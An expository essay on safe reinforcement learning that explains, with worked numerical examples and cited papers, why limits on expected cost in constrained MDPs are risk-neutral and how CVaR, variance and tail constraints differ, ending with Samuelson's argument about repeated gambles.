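# Why limits on expected cost do not express risk aversion, and what CVaR and other risk measures change

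## Safety costs, budgets and a choice between two policies

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents to do a task well while limiting the harm they cause. Its most common method measures harm as a number, called a cost, and limits the average cost. The average doesn't show how harm varies from one occasion to the next. An agent that does slight damage every time it operates can have the same average cost as one that does none for months and then causes a disaster. Researchers have therefore proposed limiting other quantities, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few per cent of cases.

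### Agents, runs and costs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A run is one episode from start to finish, and training adjusts the policy to increase R, the total reward of a run.

The same policy gives different totals in different runs because the starting state varies, the environment is partly random, and the policy may choose actions at random. Algorithms therefore optimize the expected value of R, also called the mean, which is found by multiplying each possible total by its probability and adding the results. The average total over many runs comes close to this number.

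Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. By default, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies running tasks in which a simulated robot instead incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The cost of a run, C, is the sum of the costs of its steps, so in these tasks it is the number of steps spent speeding. Their runs last up to 1,000 steps, and the budget d, the ceiling the designer sets, is 25.

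The standard model that puts these pieces together is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, the distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and the budget. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further influence from the past.) The agent's problem is then:

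maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for expected value. The second half of the line is the expected-cost limit. A designer can add further costs, each with its own budget, and many papers discount later steps so that they count for less, but one undiscounted cost is enough to raise all the questions that matter here. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the model to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Altman proved that when the states and actions are finite in number and some policy can meet the budget, there is an optimal policy that looks only at the current state, though it may have to choose some of its actions at random.

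An expected-cost limit is one option among several. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways to write a safety constraint, including a ban on exceeding the budget in any run at all, and count the limit on expected total cost among the most popular. They put its popularity down to convenience. The cost total has the same mathematical form as the reward total, and means add up, so for any number λ

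E[R − λC] = E[R] − λE[C].

An algorithm can therefore subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and treat the result as an ordinary reward. The number λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. During training, the algorithm raises λ when the measured mean cost is above d and lowers it when the mean is below d. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) described using a separate cost with a bounded mean as "becoming standard practice" in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. According to Tetteh and Fleming, most methods still limited the mean in 2026.

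### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty for harm from the reward is simpler than setting a budget, but it can make harmful behavior worthwhile. OpenAI's announcement of Safety Gym gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip turns out to be high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

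A large penalty can also make an agent too cautious. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a simulated car to make unprotected left turns and to merge onto a highway. A collision gave a reward of −50, and a completed manoeuvre gave between 10 and 60, depending on speed. When they raised the collision penalty to make the car drive more safely, for instance to −1,000, it often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

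Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, argue that this difficulty is general, because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce a given safety requirement. They add that a cost function is easier to reuse than a reward function. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product helps little with the next. Safety requirements also tend to have a level of cost below which further reductions do not make the system usefully safer, and a budget is a natural way to mark that level.

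Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a more recent version of the case in *Position*, which covers deep learning in general. A budget is in the same units as the thing it limits, so anyone can check whether a trained model meets it, whereas a penalty weight only sets a rate of exchange between two goals. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero, and getting within one percentage point of that level takes seven full training runs with different weights. They also construct a small problem in which no weight works. Below a certain value, the requirement has no effect on the solution, and above it, the solution overshoots the requirement and does much worse on the main goal. They limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may suit a preference better.

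*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a training method for robots that follow verbal instructions. The method estimates task reward and safety cost separately because a robot can make progress on its instructions while bumping into things, or touch nothing and make no progress.

None of this protects against a badly chosen cost function. If the function leaves out some kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm and stay under budget. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. That is fair, but the learned cost is only as good as those judgements. The argument about averages applies even when the cost function is right.

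### Mean, spread and tail

A limit on the mean cost allows individual runs to exceed the budget. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that costs 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is under their budget of 25, but one run in ten costs four times the budget.

Runs over budget can also be common. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, describe a task of two steps. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for no reward and no cost. The budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of runs it moves twice and exceeds the budget with a cost of 2. The excess is only 0.05 in these runs, whereas it is large in Tetteh and Fleming's example, and a description of cost has to be able to distinguish the two cases.

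The distribution of C gives every cost that a run can have and the probability of each. A few summary numbers describe parts of this distribution, and Tetteh and Fleming's example shows how they work.

The variance measures spread as the expected squared distance between a run's cost and the mean. In the example, 90% of runs cost 10 less than the mean and 10% cost 90 more, so the variance is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 8,100 = 900. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 30, and is in the same units as the cost.

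A quantile is a cost level that a given share of runs does not exceed. In the example, the 90% quantile is 0 because nine runs in ten have zero cost, and the 95% quantile is 100. The tail is the high-cost end of the distribution, here the ten runs with nonzero cost.

### The steady policy and the gambling policy

Suppose a designer can choose between two policies that earn the same reward. The steady policy costs exactly 10 in every run. The gambling policy costs 0 in 99% of runs and 900 in the remaining 1%. Under the steady policy, the speeding robot might go slightly too fast for ten steps of each run. Under the gambling policy, it might keep to the limit in almost every run but lose control of its speed for 900 of the 1,000 steps in one run out of a hundred.

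| | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | always 10 | 0 in 99% of runs, 900 in 1% |
| Mean cost | 10 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | about 89.5 |
| Highest cost of a run | 10 | 900 |
| Expected total over 1,000 runs | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The mean of the gambling policy is 0.01 × 900 = 9. Its variance is 0.99 × 9² + 0.01 × 891² = 8,019, which gives the standard deviation in the table.

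A risk-neutral designer looks only at the mean, and so is indifferent between any two cost distributions with the same mean. Of these two policies, that designer takes the gambling policy, because 9 is less than 10. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of alternatives to the classic approach of minimising expected cost, also calls that approach risk-neutral. A risk-averse designer will accept a somewhat higher mean to avoid spread or extreme outcomes, and may well accept one more unit of average cost to avoid the runs that cost 900. Risk aversion is a matter of degree, however. If the bad run cost 100, the gambling policy would have a mean of only 1, and many people who turn down the original gamble would take that one.

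A risk-averse designer cannot use a limit on expected cost to rule out the gambling policy and keep the steady one, because any budget that allows the steady policy also allows the gambling policy.

The numbers are invented, but the comparison comes from *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Sjölund, 2023), a short paper on controlling the water level in a pair of tanks. After introducing the CMDP, Zhang and Sjölund say that methods relying on expected cost will favor a policy with lower cost and higher variance over one with slightly higher cost and much lower variance. This goes slightly beyond the CMDP itself, in which lowering the mean cost further has no benefit once the agent is under budget. The preference appears when the algorithm still penalizes mean cost, as it does while the Lagrange multiplier is above zero.

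Yang and colleagues had made a similar remark in *WCSAC* two years earlier, and theirs follows directly from the CMDP. They compare two policies that both satisfy the limit, one with a higher reward and a more variable cost. The CMDP selects that one because, once both satisfy the limit, only reward counts. Both papers draw on Tang and colleagues, who said in 2019 that ordinary reinforcement learning also selects the policy with the higher mean reward, however widely its results vary.

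Zhang and Sjölund equate higher variance with higher risk. This makes no difference when comparing the steady and gambling policies, because the gambling policy has both higher variance and higher extreme costs. But runs with unusually low costs also increase variance, so in other cases the policy with higher variance may not have the higher extreme costs. The choice then depends on which of the two the designer wants to avoid.

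Several of the alternatives to the mean look at only the most costly fraction of runs, written α throughout. With α = 0.1 the measure covers the worst 10% of runs, and with α = 0.01 the worst 1%, which for the gambling policy are exactly the runs that cost 900. A small α expresses strong risk aversion. At α = 1 the average covers every run and equals the mean, which is why Yang and colleagues call that setting risk-neutral. Some authors count from the other end and write 0.95 for the worst 5% of runs, which is α = 0.05 here.

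A designer who prefers the steady policy can keep the limit on expected cost if changing it is not worth the trouble. The main alternatives are to change the cost function so that severe runs count for more, penalise variance, limit the probability of a bad run, or limit the average cost of the worst runs (CVaR).

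## Why a limit on expected cost is risk-neutral

The claim that every budget admitting the steady policy also admits the gambling policy follows from how a mean is calculated. If a run can cost c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

E[C] = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Each outcome contributes its probability times its cost, so the mean is linear in the probabilities. A disaster that becomes ten times worse and ten times rarer contributes the same amount as before. The gambling policy costs 900 in 1% of runs. If all other runs cost nothing, its mean cost is 9, the same as for policies that cost 90 in 10% of runs, 9,000 in 0.1%, or 90,000 in 0.01%. Any limit on expected cost therefore either allows all four policies or rules out all four.

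The objection to this is older than safe reinforcement learning. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, rejected the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare, severe accident with a frequent, mild one. They preferred to describe a risk by a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The steady policy's curve stays at 100% up to a cost of 10, and the gambling policy's curve stays at 1% up to a cost of 900. Both then fall to zero. The mean is the area under the curve, which is 10 × 1 = 10 for the steady policy and 900 × 0.01 = 9 for the gambling policy. It keeps no other information about the curve's shape.

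Kaplan and Garrick concluded that no single number is enough to convey a risk. This objection also applies to variance and CVaR, since each is a single number. But a constraint is either met or not, so a designer must reduce the risk curve to something simpler and can only choose which parts of it should count.

Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, explained that decision-makers should consider more than the expected value because it describes the average outcome over all similar cases, while managers are most concerned with the particular case in front of them.

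*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) makes the same criticism of expected cost, but its main example shows a different problem. It compares two runs with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row, and treats the longer violation as more harmful. If the totals are equal, no statistic of C can distinguish the runs, because adding up the step costs discards their order. A limit on CVaR would also miss the difference, so the designer would need a different cost function.

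### Budgets and multipliers

The steady policy has a mean cost of 10 and the gambling policy a mean of 9. Both pass with a budget of 10 or more, only the gambling policy passes with a budget of at least 9 but less than 10, and both fail below 9. Tightening the budget therefore excludes the steady policy first. In any pair of policies, the one with the lower mean passes every budget that the other passes. To exclude only the gambling policy, the designer would have to set a minimum on expected harm, which would be absurd.

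A penalty on cost doesn't help either. Suppose both policies earn reward R, and the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost. Their scores are

steady: R − 10λ  
gambling: R − 9λ

The gambling policy scores λ higher than the steady policy, so it ranks first for every positive multiplier and ties at λ = 0. Only a negative multiplier, which rewards the agent for causing harm, would put the steady policy first. If the rewards differ, the steady policy ranks first when its reward is more than λ higher. But that is because of its reward, and its score would be the same if its cost were erratic with the same mean.

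Adjusting the multiplier during training leaves the limit risk-neutral, as Tetteh and Fleming point out. The adjustment depends only on the difference between the mean cost and the budget. Their example policy has a cost of 100 in one run out of ten and zero in the others, so its mean cost is 10, which is 15 below their budget of 25. A policy with a cost of 10 in every run has the same mean, so the algorithm makes the same adjustment for both if its estimates of the mean are accurate.

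### Spreading costs without changing the mean

The gambling policy's cost has a wider spread than the steady policy's and a slightly lower mean. Comparing the gambling policy with one that costs exactly 9 in every run isolates the effect of spread. The gambling policy's cost is 9 plus a random disturbance that averages zero, which is −9 with probability 99% and +891 with probability 1%.

Economists call this kind of change a mean-preserving spread. It moves probability from the middle of a distribution toward both ends without changing the mean. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) proved that three ways of saying that distribution B is riskier than distribution A are equivalent: B results from applying a series of such spreads to A, or is the limit of such a series; B has the same distribution as A plus noise that averages zero whatever the outcome drawn from A; and every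 risk-averse person likes A at least as much as B. They wrote about payoffs, and their risk-averse person gains less and less from each additional unit. When outcomes are costs, a risk-averse person is someone for whom each additional unit of harm is at least as bad as the one before.

A mean-preserving spread makes the cost C more variable but leaves E[C] unchanged, so it cannot change whether a policy satisfies E[C] ≤ d. It also leaves the penalized objective E[R] − λE[C] unchanged if the reward stays the same. An expected-cost limit is therefore risk-neutral in the strict sense, because it treats all cost distributions with the same mean alike. Oh's lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrate this with two cost distributions whose means both equal the budget. One has a higher chance of failure, but the constraint gives no basis for preferring the other.

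Rothschild and Stiglitz's result does not settle the choice between the steady and gambling policies, because the two have different means. Every risk-averse designer would prefer a certain cost of 9 to the gamble, but whether they would also prefer a certain cost of 10 depends on how risk-averse they are. A designer who is only slightly risk-averse could reasonably choose the gambling policy. But a designer who prefers the steady policy cannot express that preference through any value of d or λ.

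A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but a distribution can have a higher variance without being riskier in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. Suppose one policy costs 8 in 99% of runs and 108 in the other 1%, while another costs 0 in 70% of runs and 30 in the other 30%. Both have a mean cost of 9. The second has the higher variance (189 against 99), but a designer who is mainly worried about costs above 50 will prefer it.

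### Lower mean cost or higher reward

Zhang and Sjölund remark that expected-cost methods favor the policy with the lower mean cost, while Yang and colleagues remark that such methods favor the policy with the higher reward. The first preference arises when the method penalizes expected cost, and the second when it limits expected cost and both policies already satisfy the limit.

With a budget of 25, the steady and gambling policies both have expected costs well below the limit. If they earn the same reward, they are equally good solutions to the CMDP, and the agent may end up with either. Otherwise, the policy with the higher reward is the better solution, so the gambling policy is better if it earns 101 and the steady policy earns 100. A training algorithm may favor the policy with the lower mean cost for a while, but this effect fades once the agent is safely within budget, because the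 multiplier then falls toward zero.

Zhang and Sjölund's remark is correct when there is a positive penalty on every unit of cost, but their own method does not use such a penalty. It chooses the action that minimizes

−(expected reward) + κ × max{0, cost measure − d}

where κ is a fixed weight. The second term penalizes only the part of the cost measure that exceeds the budget. Zhang and Sjölund use CVaR as the cost measure. To test their remark about expected cost, one can put the mean in its place and compare the steady and gambling policies:

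| Budget d | Penalty on steady policy | Penalty on gambling policy | Preferred at equal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5κ | 4κ | gambling |
| 9.5 | 0.5κ | 0 | gambling |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | neither |

So their description holds for budgets below 10 but not for larger ones. Their conclusion that the resulting policy is not risk-averse is still correct, because the steady policy gains no advantage from being steady at any budget.

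An expected-cost limit is not risk-seeking either, because more variation in cost does not make the limit easier to meet. The danger arises in tasks where risky behavior earns more reward. For example, a robot may finish sooner by passing close to hazards, and the constraint does not discourage this as long as the mean cost stays within the limit. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "expectation myopia" for this problem, in which a policy can meet the limit by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

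The limit does restrict extreme costs somewhat. *BCPPO* (2026), a paper on another tail-sensitive training method, notes that constraints on mean cost can improve the tail indirectly, though they do not specify how it should behave. In the speeding tasks, for instance, every run costs between 0 and 1,000, so with a mean of at most 25, no more than one run in 40 can reach 1,000. A tighter budget lowers that maximum share, and defenders of expected-cost limits use this fact.

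### An optimum that exceeds the budget in 95% of runs

In a two-step task from Yang and colleagues, each move adds 1 to both the reward and the cost, and the budget is 1.95. Their policy, which moves with probability 0.9 at each step, already goes over budget in 81% of runs.

They describe this as roughly what the Lagrangian method would find. The exact solution exceeds the budget even more often. If the agent moves with probability p at each step, its mean reward and its mean cost are both 2p. The best policy therefore uses the whole budget:

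2p = 1.95, so p = 0.975.

The agent then moves twice with probability 0.975², or about 0.951. So the optimal policy goes over budget in about 95% of runs, even though it satisfies the constraint exactly.

Other policies are also optimal, since any policy with a mean cost of 1.95 has the highest permitted reward. The agent could always move at the first step and then move at the second with probability 0.95, which puts exactly 95% of runs over budget. It could also toss a biased coin once at the start, moving twice with probability 0.975 and otherwise not at all, which puts 97.5% of runs over budget. No optimal policy puts fewer than 95% of runs over budget, because a run costs 0, 1 or 2, and even if every other run costs 1, a mean of 1.95 requires 95% of runs to cost 2.

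If the 1.95 budget applied to every run instead, the agent could move only once per run, for a reward of 1. The expected-cost limit nearly doubles the reward but allows almost every run to go over budget. The example is somewhat artificial, because the excess is only 0.05 and costs are whole numbers, so a run cannot land just under the budget. It still shows that an optimal policy under such a limit may not keep even a typical run within budget, let alone the worst ones.

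### Why the best policy often tosses a coin

Every optimal policy in the two-step task is randomized, although the task itself is deterministic. This is common in CMDPs, so a limit on expected cost can produce a policy that gambles even when the environment is predictable.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three routes at the start of each run, and the budget is 10:

| Choice of route | Mean reward | Mean cost | Highest cost of a run |
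|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary route | 101 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 200 | 900 | 900 |
| Shortcut in one run out of 90, otherwise slow route | 101.1 | 10 | 900 |

The shortcut alone is far over budget, while the ordinary route costs 10 every time and is just within it. The optimal policy for this CMDP randomly takes the shortcut in one run out of 90 and the slow route in the rest. Its mean cost is also 10, but it earns 0.1 more reward on average than the ordinary route. Compared with the slow route, the shortcut yields 100 extra reward for 900 extra cost, or about 0.11 per unit, while the ordinary route yields 0.10 per unit. The best policy uses the budget where each unit of mean cost brings the most reward, even if this concentrates all the harm in a few runs.

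Expected reward and expected cost are linear, so when an agent chooses at random between two policies at the start of a run, each is a weighted average of the two policies' values. Often one policy earns more reward but exceeds the cost limit, while the other stays below it. The agent can then set the odds so that its expected cost equals the limit, and earn more on average than if it always followed the second policy.

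Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a result of this kind for systems that run indefinitely, with a limit on the long-run average cost. If at least one policy meets the limit, the agent can get the best reward by following either a policy with one fixed action in each state or a mixture of two such policies. To follow a mixture, the agent tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between the two policies. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints on discounted totals, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomization. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state, which is still enough to produce a gamble like the robot's.

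*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a small example in which safe runs make up for unsafe ones. There are two rewards, one to maximize and one whose mean must be at least zero, and only the first step matters. An agent that starts on the right gets +1 on both. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for 0 on both, or move, for +1 on the main reward and −1 on the other. Suppose 80% of runs start on the left. If the agent always stays there, its mean main reward is 0.2. If it always moves, its mean main reward is 1, but the constrained reward averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which breaks the limit. The best policy moves in a quarter of the runs that start on the left. This doubles the mean main reward to 0.4 and brings the mean constrained reward to exactly zero, because the runs that start on the right offset the violations on the left.

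The post also explains why finding the right multiplier does not solve the problem. In the delivery example, the right value is λ = 1/9. At that value, the slow route scores 100 and the shortcut scores 200 − 900/9 = 100, so every mixture of the two also scores 100, and an agent that maximizes this score might as well always take the shortcut. With a slightly lower λ, the shortcut is best in every run, and with a slightly higher one, the slow route is. Maximizing the penalized score therefore never singles out taking the shortcut in one run in 90, and the training algorithm has to reach that proportion by other means.

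Randomizing loses its advantage if the agent has to stay within the limit whatever happens. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) contrasts this case with a limit on an average. When the limit applies to an average, mixing a safe action with one that violates the limit can be strictly better than always taking the safe action. When the limit must hold after every step, the violation still appears one step later on the branch where the agent took the unsafe action, so every action the agent might take has to be acceptable by itself.

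A designer could also forbid randomization directly. The blog post gives a practical reason to do so: people find it hard to accept a die roll as the explanation for what a website or a self-driving car did. Recording the random numbers would make the decision reproducible, but it would not settle who is accountable for it. However, the best fixed policy can earn much less reward than the best randomized one, and even checking whether any fixed policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. A ban would also leave some gambling policies available, because a fixed policy's costs can still vary with chance events in the environment.

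## The defence of expected-cost limits: tighter budgets and many repetitions

An expected-cost limit is risk-neutral, but there can still be good reasons to keep it. Expected costs are easy to compute, and a low enough budget also restrains the worst runs. If a system runs thousands of times, its average cost will be close to the expected cost, so the expected cost may be what its operator actually bears per run.

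### Why the mean is cheap to compute

Mean costs obey the Bellman equation, which breaks a calculation about a whole run into single steps. Let V(s) be the mean cost still to come when the agent is in state s. Then

V(s) = (mean cost of the next step) + Σ P(s′) V(s′)

where P(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. Suppose the speeding robot's next step costs 1. With probability 0.9 it then stays stable and can expect a further cost of 4, and with probability 0.1 it starts to stumble and can expect a further 200. Its mean cost to come is 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.6.

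The equation does not need to include the cost so far, because past cost adds the same amount to every possible continuation. An algorithm can start with rough guesses for V and correct each one using the guesses for the next states. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates future reward in the same way, so the same code can estimate future cost.

A tail average is harder to break into separate calculations for each next state. If every stumbling run costs more than any stable one, the worst 10% of the robot's runs are exactly the stumbling ones, and their average is 1 + 200 = 201. To compute this, the algorithm has to work out which continuations belong to the worst runs overall, because averaging the worst 10% from each next state would give a different answer.

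For small problems with known probabilities, Kushwaha and colleagues describe an even simpler method, which solves for how often the agent takes each action in each state. Mean reward and mean cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Most risk measures cannot be written as weighted sums of these frequencies, so they do not fit this linear program.

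Larger problems need the Lagrange multiplier, which turns the limit into a penalty on cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that for a broad class of policies, searching for the best multipliers gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem. That search is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, although solving the penalised task for each multiplier value can still be hard.

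Even the right multiplier may fail to produce the right policy, as with the delivery robot's shortcut. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. No fixed weights on the three goals make an agent learn this behaviour. The researchers propose to keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent operates.

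### How a low mean restrains the worst runs

Suppose costs cannot be negative, as when the cost counts unsafe steps. Divide the runs into the worst share α and the rest. Then

E[C] = α × (average of the worst share) + (1 − α) × (average of the rest).

The last term is at least zero, so

average of the worst share ≤ E[C] / α.

The left-hand side is the CVaR. The bound also follows from a formula in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), in which CVaR is the minimum of θ + E[max{0, C − θ}]/α over all numbers θ. Setting θ = 0 gives E[C]/α, so the CVaR is at most E[C]/α.

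A designer who wants the worst fraction α of runs to average at most d can therefore set a mean budget of αd. In the speeding tasks, where d is 25, a mean budget of 2.5 guarantees that the worst 10% of runs average at most 25. This budget may be stricter than necessary, since Tetteh and Fleming found some policies with safe tails after training with budgets of 5 and 10.

A low expected cost also limits how often anything goes wrong. Wachi and colleagues show that if each unsafe step costs 1, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least the probability of having any. A budget of 0.01 therefore allows unsafe steps in at most 1% of runs.

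Both guarantees fail if safe behavior can have a negative cost. A policy that costs −10 in 90% of runs and 90 in the other 10% has a mean cost of zero, but its worst 10% of runs average 90.

The tail average equals the bound when all the cost falls in the worst share of runs. For the gambling policy, the worst 10% of runs consist of the 1% that cost 900 and another 9% that cost nothing. They average 90, which equals the bound of 9/0.1. For the steady policy, the bound is 100, but the tail average is 10.

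Trained agents can fall near either end. On a task where a robot pushes a box among hazards, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 20 and an average of 204 in the worst tenth of runs, so those runs accounted for practically all the cost. (The ratio of the two cannot exceed 10 and appears to only because of rounding.) On a running task, one method's policies had a mean of 308 and a worst-tenth average of 597, a ratio of only 1.9. A mean budget substitutes well for a tail limit in the first case but is needlessly strict in the second.

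### A budget of zero

With a budget of zero, there is no difference between limiting the mean and limiting the tail. If costs cannot be negative and their mean is zero, the probability of a run with any cost is zero, so the expected-cost limit becomes a ban on unsafe steps.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) recommend a zero budget in *SB-TRPO* where any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. They accept positive budgets for "soft" costs like wear or battery use. In their view, a zero budget for catastrophes matches the real requirement, because a positive one would permit some of what nobody finds acceptable. Designers can also still use existing algorithms with a zero budget.

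A zero budget also keeps the agent's task simple. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that when a cost limit must hold with probability one, a policy that looks only at the current state is not enough in general, and the agent must also track how much of its budget remains. An agent with a zero budget doesn't need to do this, because it never has any budget to spend.

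A zero budget is hard to meet in practice. Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing algorithms with a zero budget on seven simulated tasks and compared them with their own method, which requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available. On one of the harder navigation tasks, their method finished 68% of runs without any cost. The safest of the other algorithms finished 88% without cost, but its average reward was negative. A zero budget is particularly difficult for Lagrangian methods because measured cost never falls below it, so the multiplier can only rise. The agent may therefore stay unsafe if the multiplier starts too low, or overly cautious if it starts too high.

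Still, when Wagner and colleagues raised the budget to 15, the existing algorithms became clearly less safe on both the easier and the harder tasks. They earned little more reward on the easier tasks and modestly more on the harder ones. This supports tight budgets, at least for these tasks. But it doesn't help a designer whose useful policies all carry some risk, because a budget of zero rules them all out.

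### What the guarantee costs

To guarantee that the worst 10% of runs average no more than 10, the designer needs a mean budget of 1. The steady policy meets the requirement, since its worst 10% of runs average exactly 10. But its mean is also 10, so the budget excludes it. The same guarantee for the worst 1% of runs would need a budget of 0.1.

A budget of 1 excludes both the steady policy and the gambling policy, but it still admits a rarer gamble that costs 900 in one run out of a thousand, for a mean of 0.9. The guarantee holds for this policy, since its worst 10% of runs average 9.

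Cutting the delivery robot's budget from 10 to 1 likewise makes the disaster ten times rarer but no smaller. With a budget of 10, its best policy takes the shortcut, at a cost of 900, in one run out of 90. With a budget of 1, it takes the shortcut in one run out of 900 and earns 100.11 on average. Using the ordinary route in one run out of ten would use up the same budget and never cost more than 10, but it would earn only 100.10 on average.

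How much a low budget restricts the choice of policies depends on the kind of cost. A car in normal operation has no collisions, so a very low budget for collisions excludes few policies that anyone would want. But where ordinary work always causes a little harm, such as wear, an equally low budget may exclude every policy except doing nothing.

### A thousand runs

The mean can also be defended without a tighter budget if the policy is run many times. By the law of large numbers, the average cost of independent runs of the same policy approaches the mean as the number of runs grows, so the policy with the lower mean should cost less in total. Haimes objected that managers care about the particular case in front of them, but the operator of a large fleet has thousands of cases.

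Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a related result for a single agent that operates indefinitely. If some policy meets every requirement with room to spare and certain technical conditions hold, an agent that keeps adjusting its multipliers will meet its limits on long-run averages with probability one. This is stronger than meeting them in expectation, but it does not establish how long the averages take to settle, which can be a very long time for rare disasters.

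Over 1,000 runs, the steady policy costs exactly 10,000 and the gambling policy costs 9,000 on average. Eleven disasters cost 9,900 and twelve cost 10,800, so the gambling policy costs more than the steady one if there are at least twelve disasters. If runs are independent, the probability of this is about 30%.

| Number of runs | Steady policy, total | Gambling policy, mean total | Standard deviation | Chance that gambling costs more |
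|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 895 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,832 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 8,955 | about 12% |
| 45,000 | 450,000 | 405,000 | 18,996 | about 1% |

The chance that the gamble goes badly rises at first as runs are added, because a single run is unlikely to include a disaster and a thousand runs are almost certain to include several. The defence is right that the gamble's lower mean gives the better result almost every time in the long run, but in this example that takes about 45,000 runs.

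### Samuelson's objection

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson attacked the idea that repetition makes a gamble acceptable. He had offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. With 100 bets, his chance of coming out ahead would have been over 99%.

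Samuelson replied that this looks only at the probability of a loss and ignores its size, which could now reach $10,000. He proved that someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series. However the first 99 bets turn out, this person would rather skip the last one. That leaves a series of 99 bets, and the same reasoning removes the last bet again and again until none are left.

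The theorem also applies to the two policies. If a designer prefers a steady run to a gambling run no matter how much harm has already occurred, they should also prefer 1,000 steady runs to 1,000 gambling runs, even though the gambling runs cause less total harm on average.

The condition about earlier harm is essential, and not every risk-averse designer satisfies it. Take one who minimizes the expected square of the total harm. For a single run, the steady policy scores 10² = 100 and the gambling policy 0.01 × 900² = 8,100, so the steady policy is much better. For N runs, the scores are

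steady: 100N²  
gambling: 81N² + 8,019N

and the gambling policy is better from N = 423 onward. This designer consistently refuses one gambling run and accepts a thousand. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply because once the harm has passed 4,000, the designer would accept even a single gambling run.

Samuelson warned in a footnote against stretching the theorem this far. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and argued that accepting a long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility and quite usual. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, defended Samuelson's position for people who grow less averse to a given bet as they get richer, a common assumption in economics. With one such utility function, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it 11 times. The argument from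 repetition therefore depends heavily on whether past losses make the next gamble harder or easier to accept, and it is weak for a designer who becomes more cautious as harm mounts.

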